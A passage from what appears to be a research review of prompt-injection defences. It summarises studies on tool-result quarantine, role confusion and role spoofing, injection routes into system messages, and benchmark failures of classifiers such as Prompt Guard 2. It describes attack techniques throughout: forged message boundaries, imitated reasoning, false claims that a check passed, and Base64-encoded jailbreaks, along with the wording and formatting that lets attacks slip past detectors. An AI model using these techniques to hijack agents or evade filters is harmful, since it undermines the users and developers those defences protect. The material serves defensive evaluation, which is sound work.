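How an injected instruction was presented also mattered. Models resisted 75.4% of instructions that the benchmark simply appended to a tool's output, but only 64.0% when the text also imitated a message boundary, acknowledged the genuine content and told the model to pause its original task. These additions should make the attack easier for filters to detect, since an explicit demand to switch tasks resembles the overrides that Prompt Guard 2 is meant to catch. The plain instructions contain less for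 such a filter to recognise, and they still worked about a quarter of the time.

A warning in the system message takes fewer resources than a filter. The average tool-channel ASR fell from 36.6% with no warning about tool results to 23.8% with a detailed one. The benefit again depended on the model. Grok 4.20 went from resisting 31% of injections to 89%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same level and reached only 35%.

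A model that resists an injection can usually still complete the user's task. McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 responses in which the model had resisted, and a judge rated 79% of the user's tasks as fully completed and another 17% as substantially completed. If a model already resists most injections, a filter that discards whole tool results could do more harm by preventing tasks from being completed than good by stopping a few attacks.

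### Putting untrusted text in a tool result on purpose

If tool results have the lowest rank, developers might protect an application by putting all untrusted text in them. Anthropic's guidance for Claude recommends putting third-party content in tool results. Gros and Gleave (2026) expected this approach to work and tested it on LLMs acting as judges in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*.

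Seven models performed three judging tasks: deciding whether an answer to a school maths problem was correct, scoring a reply from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two replies. The untrusted text was the answer under review. Some layouts put it in the user message, and others presented it as the result of a tool call that the model had supposedly made. Some layouts also included a warning not to trust the answer.

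To attack each layout with similar effort, Gros and Gleave had other LLMs write an attack, see how often it worked on 20 questions, and revise it over seven turns. They repeated the search 18 times for each combination of task, model and layout, then tried the best attack from each search on 60 new questions. The table gives the average ASR on the maths task, where success means the judge accepts an answer containing no solution.

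| Model | Everything in the user message | Judge's instructions in the system message | Answer in a tool result | System message with warning | Tool result with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
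| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50% | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Gros and Gleave compared layouts with and without the tool result 60 times across the three tasks. The tool result clearly raised the attack success rate in 29 comparisons and clearly lowered it in one (Gemma on the maths task with the warning). The other 30 were inconclusive. The effect was strongest on the maths task and much weaker on the task of choosing between two replies, where attacks on most models rarely worked in any layout.

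Many of the successful attacks included a claim that an earlier check had verified the answer. Gros and Gleave suspect that models are more likely to accept such claims in a tool result because tools are usually a reliable source of facts in training. This seems plausible to me, though perhaps incomplete, because the instruction hierarchy ranks commands, and a false report of a check doesn't have to contain a command.

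 A filter that looks for overrides would probably miss it for the same reason.

The result has limits. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and when Gros and Gleave replayed the maths attacks against GPT-5.4 mini with medium reasoning, the ASR for the tool layout fell from 97% to 27%. They also cite an earlier test in SecAlign, a paper on training models to resist injections, where GPT-4o mini had an ASR of 1% with the data in a dummy tool's output. That test used a simple override and didn't search for better attacks. The models were also judging answers, which is different from running an agent. Still, a developer can't assume that moving text into a tool result makes it safer, and should test both layouts before deciding how much to rely on a filter.

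### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a more general explanation for why labels fail in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They argue that a model infers who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, so a command in a web page gains the user's authority if it sounds like something a user would write.

To measure this, they built what they call role probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes internally for each token. Ye and colleagues took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in the labels for each role: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's reply, and tool. Since the words were identical, the probe could learn only the difference that the label made. For a token with hidden state h, it gives the probability of role r as

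P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

The weights w and b come from training, and the sum runs over all roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role "Userness".

They then applied the probes to real conversations in four open models. When they put user messages inside tool labels, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%. If the models had tracked the labels reliably, Userness would have fallen close to zero.

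Ye and colleagues then tested how Userness relates to the success of attacks. They wrapped one command to upload a file of credentials in 212 different templates, some of which included a statement that the text came from the user or from a tool. They hid the wrapped commands in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and ran 1,000 attempts against the open model gpt-oss-20b. The success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest group of attempts to 70% in the highest.

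Userness still predicted success after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each template claimed. In their regression, a 10-percentage-point increase in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects a few well-worded templates. But the templates changed the surrounding text as well as Userness, and the experiment tested only one model, so it doesn't prove that Userness causes the agent to obey.

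Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing cause. Attacks that imitated a model's private reasoning inside a user message succeeded in 61% of attempts. When another LLM rewrote the forged reasoning in ordinary prose but kept the same argument, the rate fell to 10%. Style therefore mattered a great deal, although the rewrite may have changed more than style.

### Imitating the user's messages

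Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, agree that models confuse roles but find that style is only part of the reason. Models also rely on structure, the markers that separate one message from the next. Chat software uses special tokens as markers. Outside text can't contain those tokens, but it can contain ordinary characters that look like them.

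Edelman and colleagues tested content and imitation markers separately by asking models whether a snippet came from a tool. In one test, the snippet's content suggested the wrong role. In the other, random web text appeared between imitation markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about misleading content but failed on imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about misleading content. This is evidence against the view that style alone determines the role a model assigns.

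Training can make a model much better at resisting one family of injections while leaving it in need of protection from another. The open model Qwen3.5-27B completely failed the tests on both misleading content and imitation markers. Training it on misleading content helped very little against imitation markers, and training it on imitation markers didn't help at all against misleading content.

The same study contains the most direct comparison between the user and tool channels. Edelman and colleagues took the attackers' tasks from AgentDojo's office environment and sent each one either as a real user message or disguised as a user message inside a tool result. Models refuse some of these tasks no matter who asks, so the user column shows how often the model would do the task for its actual user.

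| Model | Sent by the user | Planted in a tool result | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 30% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 45% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 22% | 63% |

For four of the six models, the tool label made almost no difference. The other two obeyed the planted version about two-thirds as often as the real request. These rates are much worse than the near-perfect scores of the best models in IH-Benchmark, probably because the attack is stronger. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result, whereas a real tool might remove or alter imitation markers before the model reads them.

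Imitation markers should be easier for a filter to recognise than a plausible request, because ordinary emails rarely contain them. Edelman and colleagues propose a different kind of detector, which uses probes to estimate the role the model has assigned to each part of a tool result. The software has access to the true role, so it can raise an alarm when the estimate differs from it.

These probes were trained on conversations made of random tokens, with no attacks in them, and reportedly separated clean from spoofed examples almost perfectly. Asking the model who wrote the text worked less well. Once the attack included an instruction to lie about its source, this method caught almost none of the injections in Gemma 4 31B and 25% in Qwen3.5-27B. But the probes need access to the model's internal state, which customers of closed models don't have, and they can't detect injections that don't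 try to imitate another role.

### Outside text in the system message

An attacker who can write part of the system message doesn't need to imitate anyone. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models followed the system message in 84.6% of conflicts with the user. That would be the ASR if an attacker had written the system message, compared with about 30% for a tool result and 15% for a user message. The comparison is rough, because the instructions differ and safety training would block some harmful ones. But it suggests that the instruction hierarchy, which protects the other two channels, helps an attacker who controls the system message. OpenAI's training would make it harder for the user to overrule a poisoned system message.

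Outside text can reach the system message, or a position of similar authority, by several routes:

- An agent needs a description of each tool it can call, and the software usually supplies these descriptions before the conversation begins. If the tool comes from another company, so does the description.
- Some assistants save notes from earlier sessions and load them as background for the next one. An injection that gets into the notes can outlast the email or web page it came from.
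- Coding agents often read a file of standing instructions from the project folder, which anyone who can edit the project can change.
- Many applications build their prompts from templates, with slots for a customer's name, a document or a support ticket.

Handlebars is a templating language originally used for web pages. By default, it replaces characters such as angle brackets in inserted text so that a browser won't treat the text as code. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether this escaping also protects a prompt, using 16 scenarios and seven styles of role marker. Escaping broke the markers written in angle brackets but left some other styles untouched.

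Escaping had a modest effect on attacks. With it, the share of attempts that diverted GPT-4o mini from its task fell from 68% to 54%, and the share for GPT-4.1 mini fell only from 96% to 94%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attempt with or without escaping. Most of these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment was also not a true test of the system channel, because Rashidi sent the whole filled-in template, including the developer's instructions, as one user message. Many applications do the same, and a filter that reads the finished prompt then receives the developer's commands and the outsider's text as a single string.

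The position of text in the input may matter as much as its label. Ye and colleagues used their probes on gpt-oss-20b to measure how strongly the model represented text as a system message. Unlabelled text at the very start of the input scored close to 100%, while a correctly labelled system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. The test conversations were artificial, with their turns shuffled and their other labels removed, so they were probably unlike anything the model had processed before. If the pattern holds in normal use, the model could give text near the start more authority whatever its label, and a developer who scans only messages labelled "system" might miss some of that text.

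### Why system messages are hard to filter

The injection label in the first Prompt Guard covered any command that seemed out of place. That test is workable for an email but not for a system message, because legitimate system messages consist of commands. An instruction to recommend one product over all others might come from an attacker who tampered with the prompt or from the shop that owns the chatbot. The text is the same in both cases, so a filter would need information about who wrote it.

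Prompt Guard 2 avoids part of this problem by looking only for explicit overrides, but careful developers also mention overrides in their system messages. The stricter system messages in IH-Benchmark tell the model to ignore attempts to override its rules, and the detailed warnings about tool results describe prompt injection at length. Words like these cause false alarms on NotInject's harmless sentences, so a developer who adds such a warning to protect the tool channel could make the system message more likely to trigger a filter.

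Checking the agent's actions against the user's request doesn't reliably detect injection either. OpenAI's maths tutor is supposed to withhold what the user asks for, so a mismatch can mean that the agent is correctly following its system message. Hidden instructions that wait for a trigger, like those in Agent Security Bench, are also hard to catch this way because the agent behaves normally until the trigger appears.

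None of the experiments above is a controlled comparison, which would place the same instructions in all three channels with the same filter and model. McCauley and colleagues, Gros and Gleave, and Rashidi measured models without filters, and Edelman and colleagues tested their detector on spoofed tool results. These studies therefore provide no true-positive or false-positive rate for system messages. A rate measured on emails or chat prompts would be a poor substitute, because harmless text in those channels contains far fewer commands than system messages do.

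Developers can make the filter's task easier by scanning outside text before they merge it into the system message. The filter then checks each tool description or saved note without the developer's own commands around it. Some false alarms will remain, since a legitimate tool description may also include instructions on when to call the tool. But descriptions change rarely, so people can review the alarms. A filter with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about two false alarms per scan of 40 tool descriptions, compared with about 500 for an inbox of 10,000 emails. Alarms on saved notes are harder to review because the notes can change after every session.

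## Jailbreak prompts and hidden instructions tested with the same detectors

Testing whether a filter handles jailbreaks better than hidden instructions requires running it on both at the same threshold. *Confidently Wrong*, by Md Anas Biswas of the University of Portsmouth, does this with three released classifiers: the 86M and 22M sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and version 2 of Protect AI's injection detector. The 86M classifier missed 1.0% of jailbreaks but 69.3% of the document instructions that only redirected the model's behaviour. The gap is real, but the two percentages don't fully describe it because the share of harmless text that the classifier flagged also differed between tests.

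### The threshold and the five test sets

Biswas set each classifier's threshold on the 399 harmless prompts in the deepset collection, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, and then kept it fixed. The thresholds were very low, at 0.004 for the 86M model, 0.021 for the 22M model and 0.028 for Protect AI's. Each depends on only about four prompts, 1% of the 399.

The jailbreaks were 396 standalone prompts, many of them role-play, from a public dataset. For the document attacks, Biswas took emails and tables from BIPIA and added one instruction to the end of each. In 60 cases the instruction had harmful wording, such as a scam or misinformation. In the other 150 it only redirected the model, for example by telling it to answer in emoji, a cipher or another language. Biswas left out BIPIA's ordinary requests, such as recommending a book, because a filter arguably should let them through. But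 an unwanted request to translate the answer isn't obviously more of an attack than an unwanted request for a book recommendation.

The last set was NotInject, which contains no attacks. The table gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the false positive rate on the accompanying harmless texts.

| Test set | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M | Protect AI v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (deepset) | 53.2% missed, 1.0% FPR | 83.7% missed, 1.0% FPR | 54.8% missed, 1.0% FPR |
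| Jailbreaks | 1.0% missed, 16.6% FPR | 8.3% missed, 19.6% FPR | 13.6% missed, 1.3% FPR |
| Harmful-worded instructions in documents | 21.7% missed, 14.5% FPR | 90.0% missed, 2.7% FPR | 65.0% missed, 39.7% FPR |
| Redirecting instructions in documents | 69.3% missed, 14.5% FPR | 96.7% missed, 2.7% FPR | 69.3% missed, 39.7% FPR |
| NotInject (harmless only) | 19.2% FPR | 13.0% FPR | 46.0% FPR |

The 86M model had an excellent result on jailbreaks, but it also flagged about one in six of the harmless prompts in the same dataset. On documents, it flagged 14.5% of the harmless ones and 30.7% of those with a redirecting instruction, so a flag was only weak evidence of an attack. Protect AI's classifier did worse than chance on documents, flagging 39.7% of the harmless ones but only 30.7% of those with a redirecting instruction.

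When Biswas reset the thresholds so that each classifier flagged 1% of the harmless documents, the miss rates rose. The 86M model missed 68.3% of the instructions with harmful wording and 96.0% of the redirecting ones, and the 22M model missed every redirecting one. The original 69.3% therefore makes the classifier look better than it would at the intended false alarm rate, because it came with more than 14 times that rate.

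Protect AI's classifier gives the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of attack, because Biswas reports its miss rate on both at a true 1% false positive rate. It missed 14.1% of jailbreaks, 98.3% of the harmfully worded instructions in documents and 99.3% of the redirecting ones.

These classifiers fail on some user-style messages as well as on documents. All three missed more than half of the deepset injections, which are short prompts of the kind a user might type. They did better on jailbreaks, and Biswas attributes this to the jailbreaks' resemblance to the data these classifiers were built to catch.

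Biswas also tested a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, as an LLM judge to check whether the problem was specific to small classifiers. At its fixed threshold, the judge missed 8.1% of jailbreaks, 46.7% of harmful-worded instructions in documents and 80.5% of redirecting ones. But it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, far fewer than intended. Its AUC on redirecting attacks was 0.909, compared with 0.625 for the 86M model and 0.424 for Protect AI's. A lower threshold would probably help the judge, but no threshold separates attacks from harmless documents for the classifiers, because they give both such similar scores.

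The document results come from small samples and one source of documents. The 86M model's 21.7% miss rate is based on 13 misses out of 60, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 11.7% to 33.3%. The texts may also have been unusually short. Biswas gives a median length of 19 tokens, about one sentence, for a document including its instruction. Real emails and web pages contain much more harmless text around the attack. Every instruction in the test also came at the end of its document.

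### How low the missed attacks scored

The title of *Confidently Wrong* refers to a measure that Biswas calls severity. If p is the classifier's estimated probability that a text is an attack, severity is the average of 1 − p over the attacks it misses:

S = (1/|M|) × Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the set M of missed attacks

Suppose a filter with a threshold of 0.5 gives four attacks scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.01. It catches the first and misses the rest, so the severity S is (0.60 + 0.90 + 0.99) / 3, or 0.83. A severity near 1 means the filter scored the attacks it missed as almost certainly harmless.

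Severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test, even as miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. The low thresholds nearly guarantee this result, which Biswas presents as the central finding. A text that the 86M model misses must score below 0.004, so its severity must be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that missed attacks scored between two and thirty times lower than the threshold. For the 86M model, severity on documents was 0.998, which means that missed attacks scored about 0.002 on average. That is half the model's threshold, which hardly shows unusual confidence.

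The average score over all attacks, caught and missed, is more informative because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Biswas reports how far each classifier's scores fell short of 1 on average, and subtracting gives the averages for the 86M model:

- 0.94 on jailbreaks
- 0.23 on direct injections
- 0.09 on harmful-worded instructions in documents
- 0.003 on redirecting instructions in documents

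If a developer used a threshold of 0.5, the 86M model would miss at least 149 of the 150 redirecting attacks, since two scores of 0.5 would have raised their average to nearly 0.007.

A common safeguard is to have a person or a stronger model review texts with middling scores. It would also miss these attacks because their low scores are similar to those of harmless text.

Standard calibration checks can hide the problem too. Calibration error measures the gap between a classifier's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. The 86M model had a low error of 0.062 on the harmful-worded instructions and harmless documents together, but only 60 of those 838 texts were attacks. A filter that scored every text as zero would have had an error of 60/838, or 0.072. On the attacks alone, the 86M model's error was 0.907.

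### Do the missed attacks work?

Biswas tested how often the document attacks succeed by giving all 210 of them to two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, and asking for a summary of each document. The system message contained no warning about injections. A program checked for visible signs of success, such as emoji or a non-English reply, and an LLM judge decided the cases that had no reliable sign.

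The attacks succeeded 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one. The emoji instruction worked on every attempt. Some of the successes with scams are doubtful, because the program looked for the scam's keyword or link in the reply, and an accurate summary of a document containing a scam could also mention it. Biswas subtracted the rate at which these signs of success appeared in summaries of clean documents, but this doesn't correct for the problem, because clean documents contain no scam to mention.

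With the 86M model as a filter, 25% of attacks got through and worked on Qwen2.5-7B, and 23% on Qwen2.5-3B. The filter therefore prevented somewhat under half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also flagged 14.5% of harmless documents. With Protect AI's classifier, the rates were 26% and 29%. With the 22M model, they were 40% and 42%, so it gave almost no protection.

These figures also directly measure whether filters and models fail on the same attacks, which is rarely done. Of the attacks that the 86M model missed, 44% worked on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 37% of those it caught. On Qwen2.5-3B, 41% of the missed attacks and 45% of the caught ones worked. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Whether the filter missed an attack was therefore close to independent of whether the target model obeyed it here. Multiplying the average miss rate by the average attack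 success rate would have given a residual success rate of about 23%, near the measured values.

The result may not carry over to stronger models. Both Qwen models date from 2024, and Biswas ran them in a compressed form. A current model trained to resist familiar attack wording would follow a different set of attacks, which might overlap more with those that filters miss.

### Harmful wording or position in a document?

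Biswas concludes that the classifiers react to harmful content and not to injection structure (an instruction planted inside other text). The evidence is a two-by-two experiment that varied whether the instruction had harmful wording or merely redirected the model, and whether it stood alone or sat inside a document. The table shows the average attack score in each case.

| Classifier | Redirecting, alone | Redirecting, in a document | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document |
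|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |

If the conclusion is right, the score should change a lot between redirecting and harmful wording but little between standalone and embedded text. This is true of the 86M model. Averaged over both positions, harmful wording raised its score by about 0.086, while placing the instruction in a document lowered it by about 0.015.

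The other two classifiers show the opposite pattern, with embedding changing the score more than wording did. For the 22M model, harmful wording raised the score by only 0.008, while embedding lowered it by 0.045. For Protect AI's classifier, embedding lowered the score by about 0.30, twice the effect of wording. Harmful wording lowered that classifier's score overall instead of raising it, because standalone harmful instructions scored far lower than standalone redirecting ones.

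All three classifiers give a low score to a redirecting instruction inside a document, though apparently for different reasons. The 86M model scores redirecting instructions near zero wherever they appear. Protect AI's classifier gives the same instructions a middling score when they stand alone and a much lower one when a document surrounds them.

A follow-up test supports this reading. Biswas surrounded redirecting instructions with up to 600 characters of either an ordinary document or meaningless padding. At 600 characters, Protect AI's classifier gave an average score of 0.007 to the instructions in an ordinary document and 0.600 to those in padding. Both versions were equally long, so the harmless prose must account for the lower score. The 86M model's scores were near zero throughout.

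Even the 86M model's score can rise in response to harmless text. In another test, Biswas added a harmless sentence to each document attack, telling the filter that the text was safe. The 86M model's miss rate fell from 55.7% to 4.3%, and that of Protect AI's classifier fell from 68.1% to 18.6%. Both can evidently flag an instruction in a document when the text includes phrases typical of attacks. This is close to the intended behaviour of Prompt Guard 2, which Meta designed to recognise explicit overrides. The same sentence misled the LLM judge in some cases, raising its miss rate from 70.8% to 80.9%.

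The data support the more modest conclusion that the 86M model responds to attack-like or harmful wording, and that the other two are also sensitive to the harmless text around an instruction. *Passing the Test You Trained On* offers a rival explanation based on the form of the training data. Biswas labels the two-by-two experiment and the judge test as exploratory and says that both need repeating on other classifiers and datasets. The two-by-two averages also have no confidence intervals. An average of 0.07 probably means that a few texts scored high and the rest near zero, so replacing a handful of instructions could change the result.

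### Jailbreaks in other comparisons

A 1% miss rate on jailbreaks is unusually low, and other studies show how much the rate depends on the attacks and the settings. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) disguised 417 harmful requests with ten published jailbreak methods and tested six filters on the resulting prompts. They reported that the best two, the first Prompt Guard and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, mostly detected about 70% to 100% of the prompts before they reached the model.

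Prompt Guard's half of that result means very little, because it could not tell attacks from harmless requests. Xin and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, such as a request for a poem about the Holocaust instead of one that glorifies it, and Prompt Guard flagged all of the counterparts. The settings were probably the cause. The researchers used the combined score that Meta recommends only for third-party text, and a request to write a poem is itself an instruction.

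The o3 result is more meaningful because o3 flagged 14% of the harmless counterparts. However, it caught only 23% of the prompts that a method called AutoDAN produced against the open model Mistral 7B. Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies text by harmful topic, best balanced detection against false positives on undisguised requests, detecting 96% of the harmful ones at an FPR of 6%. When the requests carried jailbreaks written for GPT-4 Turbo, its detection rate ranged from 39%, for a method that hides the request in encrypted code, to 100%.

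The researchers used both o3 and Llama Guard to detect harmful requests, which is a different task from detecting injections. They asked o3 whether the text described harmful behaviour. An instruction to reply in emoji doesn't, so a developer can't infer much from a high detection rate here about how the same filter would handle an email containing an instruction that redirects the model.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) retested the first Prompt Guard and got very different results. Prompt Guard caught 53% to 59% of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, depending on which of three older models the attacks targeted. It flagged 0.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 100% in the earlier study. The retest used the default settings, and its harmless prompts were easier because ChatGPT wrote them and they covered matters such as asking a professor for an extension.

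The results by attack type explain the middling average:

| Jailbreak type | Caught by the first Prompt Guard | Caught by Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed role-play templates | 100% of each | 49% and 65% |
| Text encoded in Base64 | 0% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks collected from real users | 44% | 54% |
| Prompts that another LLM refined step by step (a method called PAIR) | 33–34% | 49–67% |

Llama Guard 4's figures include attacks that it caught only by checking the model's reply, which Prompt Guard doesn't do. Even so, the two filters have almost opposite strengths on role-play and encoded text. Prompt Guard catches every attack that uses a template that has circulated for years, but none of those in Base64. Its overall detection rate could therefore be nearly perfect or very low, depending on how much of the test set is well-known templates and how much is encoded text.

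Chang and colleagues also built their own filter, which compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and summaries of papers describing attack methods. It caught 91% to 93% of the jailbreak prompts before they reached the model, with a false positive rate of 1.6%. Several of the tested methods were also in the store, so the result is better evidence that the filter recognises known methods than that it stops new ones. The input check took an average of 6.8 seconds per prompt.

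### False alarms on NotInject and changing winners

Biswas's LLM judge flagged only 2.9% of the harmless sentences in NotInject, compared with 19.2% for the 86M model and 46.0% for Protect AI's classifier. This may be because a general language model is better at recognizing ordinary uses of words like "ignore".

Raising the threshold to remove these false alarms would also remove most of the protection. With thresholds set to flag 1% of NotInject's sentences, Protect AI's classifier missed about 95% of both direct injections and jailbreaks. The 86M model missed every attack in the documents.

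Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found the same weakness in Protect AI's classifier with a different set of attacks. They combined NotInject with 339 injection prompts from another dataset. The classifier caught none of the attacks at a 1% FPR and 0.3% at a 5% FPR. But on a more conventional dataset from the company Qualifire, with 1,993 injections and as many harmless prompts, it caught 33.3% at a 5% FPR, more than any detector Akinrele and Gowda trained themselves.

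By "regime-dependent" they mean that the best detector changes with the test set and with the way of measuring success. They trained detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets, then tested them on prompts from the same datasets and on three unfamiliar collections. One of their detectors was a fine-tuned copy of DeBERTa, the type of model behind Prompt Guard and Protect AI's classifier. Its results at a 1% FPR show how quickly performance can fall:

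| Test set | Attacks caught by the DeBERTa detector at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Unseen prompts from the training datasets | 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 34% |
| Injections and NotInject | 35% |
| Qualifire's injections and harmless prompts | 10% |

The 35% is an average over three training runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The training set was tiny by commercial standards, so a company with more data should do better. But the fall from 74% to 10% happened even though every text was a standalone prompt, so a detector can lose most of its accuracy without moving from user messages to documents.

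The best detector also changed in ways that a developer would struggle to predict. On the set that included NotInject, a simple model that counts words and pairs of words had the highest macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to attacks and harmless texts, and beat every neural network. But at a 1% FPR, it caught 23% of attacks, fewer than the DeBERTa detector. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that the attacks in this set contain obvious phrases that word counts can pick up, so the model may not do as well on attacks written differently.

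They then added flags for suspicious phrases, such as override language and mentions of the system prompt, to the word-counting model. On this test set, the share of attacks it caught at a 1% FPR fell from 23% to 1%. NotInject's harmless sentences contain many of the same phrases, so the flags raised their scores as well as those of the attacks.

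## Fifteen detectors tested on agents' tool outputs

Most of the tests so far used prompts or very short documents, but an agent's filter mainly reads what tools return, such as database records, lists and confirmations. *Passing the Test You Trained On*, by Zhuowen Liu of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, tests fifteen released detectors on this kind of text. The detector that did best on BIPIA caught 95.1% of the injections there at a 1% false positive rate, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The evidence for this is strong for some detectors but weaker for others.

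### Replaying tool calls without a model

AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 user tasks. Liu ran these calls in an environment with no attacks and no LLM, and recorded the 339 outputs, so any alarm on them is a false positive. The same procedure on 675 tasks from τ-bench produced another 1,533 harmless outputs.

Liu created injected outputs by putting an attack in every place where AgentDojo allows one and running the same calls again. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from the same call's output in the clean run. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack's text, but AgentDojo breaks long text into lines when it formats an output, so the search missed every copy of the benchmark's important-message attack. A detector that caught those copies would have appeared to be raising false alarms.

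τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu added InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions to product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write. For BIPIA, Liu used emails, tables and answers about code, with and without planted instructions.

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The first three columns of figures use each detector's default threshold of 0.5. For the other three columns, Liu reset each detector's threshold on each benchmark so that it flagged 1% of the benchmark's harmless texts.

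| Detector | AgentDojo outputs wrongly flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs wrongly flagged | Caught in AgentDojo at 1% FPR | Caught in τ-bench at 1% FPR | Caught in BIPIA at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
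| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave the same scores as Li and Liu's InjecGuard on every input, so the two are evidently the same classifier. Sheltron, Prismor, Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs are from 2026. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks and raised almost no false alarms.

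Liu discloses that Claude wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Liu's direction. The public scripts rebuild the test sets from the original benchmarks, so other researchers can check the figures.

### Why a detector blocks "Password updated"

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short record with the message "Password updated." PIGuard gives this record the highest possible score, 1.00. If the software drops flagged outputs, the agent never gets the confirmation, although the password has already changed. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's outputs, so this one flag makes the whole task count as blocked.

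A threshold high enough to let this message through would also let every attack through, because no attack can score higher. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections. Most of the injections score below the highest-scoring harmless outputs, so when Liu raised the threshold enough to cut false alarms to 1%, the detection rate fell to 2.1%.

Formatting causes some of the false alarms. AgentDojo returns its outputs in YAML, which puts a label before each value. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection at the default threshold. (The 20.0% is lower than the 29.5% in the table because this test used fewer harmless outputs.) Sheltron accepts a tag that identifies where a text came from. When Liu tagged τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's FPR fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

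A developer could remove the YAML labels or use the more specific tag with a few lines of code, but neither change makes a weak detector much better at finding attacks. Without the YAML labels, PIGuard caught 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% FPR. The more specific tag lowered Sheltron's detection rate on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1% at the same FPR.

A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose poorly predicts its rate on tool outputs. Protect AI's classifier flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench outputs. Prismor flagged 57.7% of a mixed collection of software documentation, emails and web text, but only 6.5% of AgentDojo outputs.

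### Does a good rank on one benchmark carry over?

Liu measured how well rankings carry over with Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of detectors and checks whether the two benchmarks put them in the same order:

K = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means as many pairs agree as disagree.

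The correlation between false positive rates on AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67, which means that, ignoring ties, about five in six pairs of detectors ranked in the same order on both. For detection at a 1% false positive rate, the correlation was only 0.28 between these two agent benchmarks, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Prismor and Sheltron almost swapped ranks between the agent benchmarks.

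None of the three detection correlations is statistically significant. But with only fifteen detectors, a moderate correlation could fail to reach significance, so the values of 0.28 and 0.31 don't show that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo is close to zero, which is stronger evidence that the rankings are unrelated.

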